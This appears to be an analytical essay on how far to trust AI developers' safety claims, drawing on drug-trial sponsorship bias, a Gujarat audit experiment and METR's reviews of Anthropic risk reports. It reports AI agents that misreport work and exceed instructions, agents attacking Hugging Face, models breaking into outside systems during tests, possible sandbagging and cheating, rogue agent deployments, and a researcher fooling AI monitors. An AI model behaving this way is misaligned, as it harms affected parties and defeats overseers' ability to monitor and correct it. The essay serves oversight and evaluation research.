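OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence that it is careful if a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. Such a company would have had reasons to, because customers would dislike an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face attack another runaway agent would have been a legal risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company would shelve such a model 80% of the time and a purely commercial one 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who was 50% confident that OpenAI is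 careful should become 67% confident. If customers could never have noticed the flaw, a commercial company might have shelved the model only 5% of the time, and the same decision would have raised the reader's confidence to 94%.

Holding back a model because it contained too much information about pathogens would be closer to that second case, since few paying customers would notice the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore stronger evidence for OpenAI's claims about how reliably its agents behave than for its claims about biological risk.

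The cancellation also did limited damage to OpenAI's business. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news, so it lost some weeks of sales and the money it had spent preparing a launch, but kept its place among the leading developers. A company that held back its best model for a year while rivals sold theirs would give much stronger evidence of its priorities. Readers also don't know how many earlier models went on sale despite similar results. Zeff calls the cancellation rare for a major developer, which could mean that most models pass comfortably or that companies seldom let a failure stop a release.

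A sound release decision also doesn't show that earlier development was safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, long before any launch review. The events of July and September 2026 are consistent with OpenAI having strict tests for products but poor monitoring of experiments. Good practice can also lapse, as Meta's reporting on bias did, so older examples of a company's candour are weaker evidence about its next report.

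## How large is the effect of sponsorship in other industries?

Nobody has yet compared enough AI safety tests to say how far a developer's stake usually shifts the results. Medical researchers have compared drug trials this way since the mid-1990s. Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and most published reports name the funder, so researchers can compare how often the results favoured the product depending on who paid.

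### Drug and device trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pools 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, as Sismondo notes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results about how well the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independent trials found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

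In sponsored trials, the conclusions also agreed with the results less often than in other trials, by a ratio of 0.83. Readers can therefore avoid some of the bias by looking at the measurements instead of the conclusions, and it would make sense to read a system card the same way.

AI safety claims are mostly about harm, and the medical evidence on how sponsorship affects reports of harm is poor. Sponsored trials were 1.37 times as likely as unsponsored ones to report favourable results about harms, but that figure comes from only four papers. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so companies might play down their products' side effects a great deal or not at all.

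Cochrane also checked whether sponsored trials were run worse than others. It found no difference in how researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. Differences in standard quality measures therefore could not explain why sponsored trials came out more favourably.

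*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis et al., 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of the 106 funded by industry together with others. The odds of a favourable result were therefore nearly 12 to 1 in the first group and about 4 to 1 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. This ratio can easily mislead, because the trials funded by industry alone were only about 1.15 times as likely to favour the product.

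Siena and colleagues say their results don't necessarily prove bias. Both groups had some company funding, so the comparison may understate the effect of sponsorship. The sample is also unusual, because trials with favorable results are probably more likely to become among the most cited.

The effect may be larger in other industries. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when industry had paid nothing. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of 19 others.

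### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

A company can get a flattering result from a properly randomised and blinded trial by testing its product against a weak alternative. Many new drugs will look good next to a placebo or a rival drug given at the wrong dose. Siena and colleagues think the bias in industry research lies more in such design choices, and in how companies interpret the results, than in how they run the trials.

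The effect of sponsorship also depends on which outcome a trial measures. A drug trial can measure what patients care about, such as heart attacks, or a surrogate endpoint that stands in for it, such as cholesterol. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) found that trials with for-profit funding had more favourable outcomes, and linked the difference mainly to surrogate endpoints in drug trials. Most dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models also use surrogates, since nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone carry out a biological attack.

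Companies can also publish selectively, and a quality check of individual trials won't reveal that others are missing. Sismondo adds that antidepressant makers often published their positive trials more than once, by combining or splitting the results.

Sismondo also argues that "sponsorship" is too mild a word. Companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most of the trials they pay for, even when the named authors include academics. Much of the medical evidence on sponsorship therefore concerns something close to what AI researchers would call a first-party result.

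### Do companies just fund better drugs?

A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to fund only trials it expects to succeed. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if none were biased. Sismondo reasons that independent funding has no consistent slant, so industry funding must bias the results. That doesn't follow if companies and independent funders test different drugs.

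*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three other trials of the same two drugs, Wyeth was not the sole funder, and Effexor did better in only one.

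Across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. The advantage was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average effect of 0.35. Oostrom found that companies did fund better drugs, which is an innocent reason for better results, and that they also chose weaker comparators. Neither can explain the 49%, because the calculation held both the drug and its comparator fixed.

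Selective publication explains most of the sponsorship effect. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, whereas adjusting for dose, trial length and type of patient made little difference. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and norms changed around the same time, so registration may not account for the whole decline.

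Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 83% when comparing only industry-funded trials, where one company may favour its own drug in one trial and a rival may favour the other drug in the next. The effect was 39% when the comparison included trials without industry funding. A reader who compares two AI developers' accounts of whose model is safer should likewise expect each developer to favour its own model.

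### Why 1.27 is not a discount

A company's result can't be corrected by dividing it by 1.27, because a ratio of favourable outcomes can have different causes. In the invented figures below, two kinds of company both get favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent researchers do, one by picking better drugs and the other by running biased trials.

| | Independent researchers | Company that picks better drugs | Company that runs biased trials |
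|---|---|---|---|
| Tested drugs that work | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| Favourable results for drugs that work | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Favourable results for drugs that don't | 30% | 30% | 57% |
| Favourable results overall | 60% | 76% | 76% |
| Chance that a drug works after a favourable result | 75% | 91% | 62% |

A reader should trust a favourable result more if it comes from the company that picks better drugs than if it comes from independent researchers, and less if it comes from the biased company. But the reader can't use the ratio of 1.27 to distinguish the two companies.

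The ratio also doesn't measure how far a biased company has moved its numbers. Suppose a trial counts as a success if the measured effect is more than 2 standard errors above zero. If effects average 1 standard error, 16% of trials succeed, and exaggerating the effects by 0.16 standard errors raises that share by a factor of 1.27. If effects average 2.5 standard errors, 69% succeed, and the same proportional increase requires an exaggeration of 0.67 standard errors, about four times as much.

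To correct a single result, a reader needs to know how much sponsorship changes the measured effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The interval of 0.85 to 1.06 includes 1, so there may have been no exaggeration.

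The result depended on how the studies defined commercial funding. Those that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration, while those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial found an average exaggeration of 12% (3% to 21%). *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary figure of 10% from the largest dataset in a newer project. The case for a discount therefore seems stronger when a company controls the test than when it only pays, and AI developers control most of their own safety tests.

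A 12% exaggeration distorts a drug's apparent benefit more when the true benefit is small. If a drug really cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, it will seem to cut them by about 30%, so the benefit will look about one and a half times its true size. If it really halves the odds, it will seem to cut them by 56%, which is much less misleading. The 12% and Oostrom's 49% are on different scales, so the gap between the two findings may be smaller than it looks.

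### Who chooses and pays the checker

Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the bias if the company being checked can choose someone lenient, as happened with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to submit an audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

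In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, and in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The engineers also visited some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

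Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of readings. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of these particle readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. AI developers also report results against thresholds, and it would be a reason for caution if many of those results fell just on the reassuring side of a threshold.

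The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. The old system's formal safeguards, including a limit on how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant and the threat of losing its licence, had not been enough to prevent false reports.

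Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The fall came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator often imposed its harshest penalties on plants far above the limit but seldom on those slightly over it, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit. More accurate reports about AI models may likewise change little unless somebody is prepared to act on them.

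Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers had helped design the system they were evaluating, and J-PAL is their own research network, so they had some stake in the system's success. But independent engineers took the measurements and the participating plants were chosen at random, which left the researchers little room to bias the result. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and rechecking across the state in 2015.

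### What carries over to AI

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and sometimes pay them, so the problems of the old Gujarat system could arise here too. The remedy would be harder to copy, because someone would need the authority to assign evaluators, and whoever rechecked their work would need the same access to models without safeguards. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has finished checking their claims about it, whereas outsiders can test the same drug for decades.

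A reader has no good reason to take the 12% or 49% from medicine off an AI developer's score, particularly when the only direct comparison, on a science benchmark, suggested a gap of about one point. The ways companies produce bias are more likely to be similar, because AI developers also choose their tests, their comparisons and what to publish. AI developers have more freedom in these choices, because drug companies now face several constraints that are mostly absent for AI safety tests.

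Drug companies must register most trials in advance to publish them in a leading journal, so outsiders can notice when a result never appears. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety framework, which often lets the company decide later which tests and scores will count.

Drug trials also share endpoints. Most antidepressant trials use the same depression scale and count the patients whose scores fall by at least half, which let Oostrom compare trials with different sponsors. AI developers share a few tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, but they often write their own tasks and set their own pass marks, so an outsider has little to compare a result with.

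Medicine sets a weaker example on sharing raw data. Siena and colleagues found public protocols (detailed study plans) for 82% of the 600 most-cited trials, but data that others could already use for only 16. Industry alone had funded 303 of the 600, and only one of those had usable data. Drug regulators do receive reports of trials that never reach a journal, and researchers have obtained many of these reports, partly through freedom-of-information requests. Oostrom needed them to show that most of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication. No comparable archive exists for AI safety tests, so researchers can't yet measure how much of a developer's good record comes from leaving out bad results.

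## What do outside reviewers find when they check a whole risk report?

A few outside reviewers have seen private evidence behind a developer's safety argument and published their opinion of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has done this most often. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them.

In at least two of those reviews, METR graded each major claim separately on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. Readers can therefore see where METR accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it. METR called a problem "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim, and "critical" if it was likely to overturn the main conclusion.

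### The pilot report on sabotage

The series began with a practice exercise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also examined nine routes to disaster, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data.

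For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and some sample test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it does. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

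METR agreed that the risk was very low. Of the 16 claims it graded, it agreed fully with 14 and mostly with the other two, although it found significant problems with the reasoning or evidence for five. Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing about them. Such a model might also recognise a test without saying so and behave well during it. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

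An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, so its published risk report was better than what it would have written alone. Bowman and colleagues say the review process also led Anthropic to change how it trains its models.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, to see whether their accounts matched. It completed only one interview before publishing, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

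### Claude Opus 4.6 and an uneventful launch

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again put the risk of sabotage at very low but not negligible. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more.

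METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are good evidence about what the model can do, because with so many users somebody would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability. They are weaker evidence about hidden aims, since a model waiting to act on such aims would also cause no incidents. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

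### A survey of 16 employees

METR was most critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The worry is that AI could take over scientific research, including research on AI itself, and make dangerous advances faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic said the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low.

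Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability for them to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants thought the threshold was unlikely to be met and one did not say.

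The missing answer matters more because the other 15 are weak evidence. The most reassuring option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents would have ticked that box whether they saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague or a chance of one in a thousand, but only the lower estimate would support a rating of "very low".

METR thought several features of the survey might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. The survey's title and introduction mentioned the risk level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key table was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers were worrying, so anyone who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake had no chance to correct it. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone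 hard. It was also sceptical of such surveys in general, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

The argument was also missing two steps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other science without arguing for this, though METR thought it was probably right. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis and people only chose the direction.

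METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of science. Anthropic's private evidence helped, but METR said it still needed evidence from outside the company. METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

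METR's agreement with Anthropic is a reason to believe that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it is no reason to believe the next report that rests on a similar survey, particularly if the model is too new for anyone outside the company to have tested it. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

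METR wrote two versions of its review, and readers need to know which one they have. The original, which METR recommends, covers the report as it stood. The updated version assumes Anthropic will make certain corrections. It finds no problems with how the report presents its evidence and mentions the missing answer mainly in a footnote and an appendix.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) highlights the less noticed disclosure that one of the company's safeguards against biological misuse had not covered some of its contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Anthropic had not detected the gap earlier. According to ai.rud.is'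 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though to no higher than "low". METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report.

The misalignment argument is more elaborate than the pilot's. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models probably aren't concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It gives four arguments for the claim about unnoticed misalignment, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat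 unlikely", but that together they show it is "very unlikely".

How much the four arguments together add to any one of them depends on how independent they are, as with evaluators who might share a mistake. If each argument had a likelihood ratio of 3, a number invented for illustration, four independent ones would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 99%. But all four may depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment, and in the worst case they would count as a single argument, which would raise the reader's confidence only to 75%.

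Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It drew only on the internal version of the report, whereas METR had been able to question Anthropic at length about the two sabotage reports.

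The reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public version than they would have from the public evidence alone. In May, the private evidence had been somewhat reassuring, so redactions can hide favorable evidence as well as unfavorable.

The section on automated research got a much closer look. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

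Much of the disagreement was about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private accounts. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but it expressed more certainty than Anthropic had.

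In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On one composite of many benchmarks, improvement was about 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow that range.

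The study also gives some support to METR's earlier doubts about surveys. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Faster individual work may not speed up the company's progress as much, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing time. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they do show how far staff impressions can be from the company's actual speedup, which the figure of 12 probably overstates.

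On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that METR had been right about July. But for nearly three months the public had only the August report. METR's objection in May, that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, also looks sound.

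### The transcripts that the first search missed

Reviewers of a risk report mostly check its argument against evidence that the developer has already collected. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that this evidence can be incomplete. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was discovered only because staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

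In March, METR had been reassured by the lack of major incidents with that same model. Its statement was about the released version in public use, so the discovery doesn't contradict it. But an early version had broken into outsiders' systems weeks before Anthropic wrote its sabotage report, and the company did not know. METR had recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because the value of a claim to have found nothing depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's later scan covered roughly 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first and found no further cases as serious, which is much better evidence that few such cases remain undiscovered.

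Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. It says it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

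The company also admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. METR had expressed doubts about the alignment assessment in both of its sabotage reviews. Those doubts turned out to concern a real weakness, though they had not changed METR's opinion of the overall risk. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

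### Conclusions that outlast their arguments

METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating every time, usually for reasons that were not the ones Anthropic had stressed.

| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's view of the case for it | What carried weight with METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant problems | The model's limited abilities, experience with earlier models |
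| March 2026, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate | METR's own tests, months of public use |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment | The models' limited abilities |
| November 2026, automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed | Public wording too firm about the speed-up | Extensive private data and interviews |

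Five agreements are very little evidence that Anthropic has good judgement even when it argues badly, because a rating of "low" is easy to get right while models are too limited to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of current models pose a low risk. A company that wrote "low" without looking would be right five times in a row about 90% of the time, and one whose method was right 99.9% of the time would do so about 99.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The real evidence is even weaker because two of the reviews concern the same model.

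METR's agreement is a second expert opinion, much of it based on information that Anthropic supplied, so it doesn't confirm the ratings either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A reviewer therefore has to use judgement, as the developer did.

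The reason METR relied on most often, the models' limited ability, is also getting weaker. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. In the cybersecurity incidents, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Long runs don't prove that a model is reliable, but these models did get into real companies' systems. If a future model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a rating of "low" will have to rest on safeguards and alignment, the parts of the case that METR found least convincing.

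Anthropic's narrower statements held up less well than its ratings. It described the pressure on the chain of thought as negligible, counted a missing answer as a no, and omitted the word "modest" when describing the survey question, which slightly overstated the result. It missed a set of transcripts and therefore an incident, explained the other incidents too favorably, and failed to notice a gap in a safeguard for months. It also wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" when it privately thought the factor might already have exceeded 2. All seven errors made things look safer than they were. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven doing so would be less than 1%.

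This calculation overstates the evidence of bias, because people checking a safety report look for false reassurance and might have missed errors in the other direction. None of the seven errors shows that anyone lied, and Anthropic disclosed several of them. But their direction is consistent with the worry that staff scrutinize comfortable findings less. A reader should therefore lean towards the less comfortable reading of a specific factual statement in a risk report, even when the overall rating seems right.

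All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose to have its reports reviewed. It may have volunteered because it expected to do well, in which case other developers' reports would probably do worse. Or its reports may contain more detail than most, giving reviewers more to criticize. We can't tell from the five reviews which explanation is right. For most of the series, Anthropic also could have stopped METR from publishing, so an even harsher review might have been withheld.

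### OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR has also worked with OpenAI, but mostly by testing its models rather than reviewing a long written argument. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR had OpenAI respond to a list of assumptions similar to the one it later gave Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the responses made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to read through GPT-5's reasoning, which suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. Since then, METR has tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. This work covers particular models and events, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's reasoning about its overall risk would hold up under the kind of review that Anthropic's received.

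METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to a review of all four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then made its own assessment rather than reviewing a case the companies had written.

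METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down.

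That is compatible with Anthropic's rating of "very low" for the same period, because a small rogue deployment that people can stop is not a catastrophe. But someone who read only Anthropic's rating might not have guessed that an outside body thought agents could plausibly escape human control at all.

METR could also test some claims directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. An experiment like this can change a reader's mind about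 a safeguard in a way that more comments on a written argument can't.

The Frontier Risk Report is less useful for deciding how far to trust any one developer, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and did not say publicly whether Google's or Meta's own safety claims were accurate. METR expected agents to become able to sustain much more robust rogue deployments within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

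## How independent are the outside evaluators?

METR is separate from Anthropic, but it could not have reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without the company's cooperation. Many third-party results depend on the developer in some way, so they may need to be discounted too. A reader can judge by how much by asking who pays the evaluator, who chose it, what it was allowed to see, who can block or cut its report, and what personal ties it has to the company. An evaluator may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

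### Who pays, and who chooses

METR does well on financial independence. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't urgently need a developer's money.

METR does accept free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell. METR could raise many millions of dollars by reselling them, although Gyges is sure it never would. METR could probably use its donations to buy some of the tokens it now gets free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Access therefore gives a developer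 more power over METR than money does.

Gyges also points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, paid for that programme, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. A donor two steps away has little influence over any particular review, so this link seems less important than METR's need for access.

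The consulting firm Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic raise a more obvious question about independence. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

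A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the company's criteria for an evaluator, meaning that the evaluator holds no shares in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture qualifies is debatable. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of the total. The firm could easily survive losing the contract, but the team doing the evaluations might not survive the loss.

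Anthropic also chose METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and says it is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Letting a developer choose its own evaluators is a weakness even when it chooses well. The Gujarat auditors were harder on plants assigned to them than on plants that had hired them. No one assigns evaluators to AI companies in this way, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to keep the developer happy.

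### Who can block or cut the report

METR's terms have varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next, even within 2026.

| METR's work | Anthropic's power over publication | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact or anonymise anything non-public | METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
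| Review of the misalignment argument, October 2026 | Could veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Embedded team, terms announced 15 October 2026 | No veto, but could require redactions in set categories | METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks them justified |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Could redact anything non-public | METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

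A company's veto over publication need not make a favourable review weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator gives good reviews to 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and that the company blocks every bad review. A good review still has a likelihood ratio of 3, because the company would have allowed it whether the model was safe or not. However, readers lose the bad reviews, and if they don't know that a review took place, they won't notice that it is missing.

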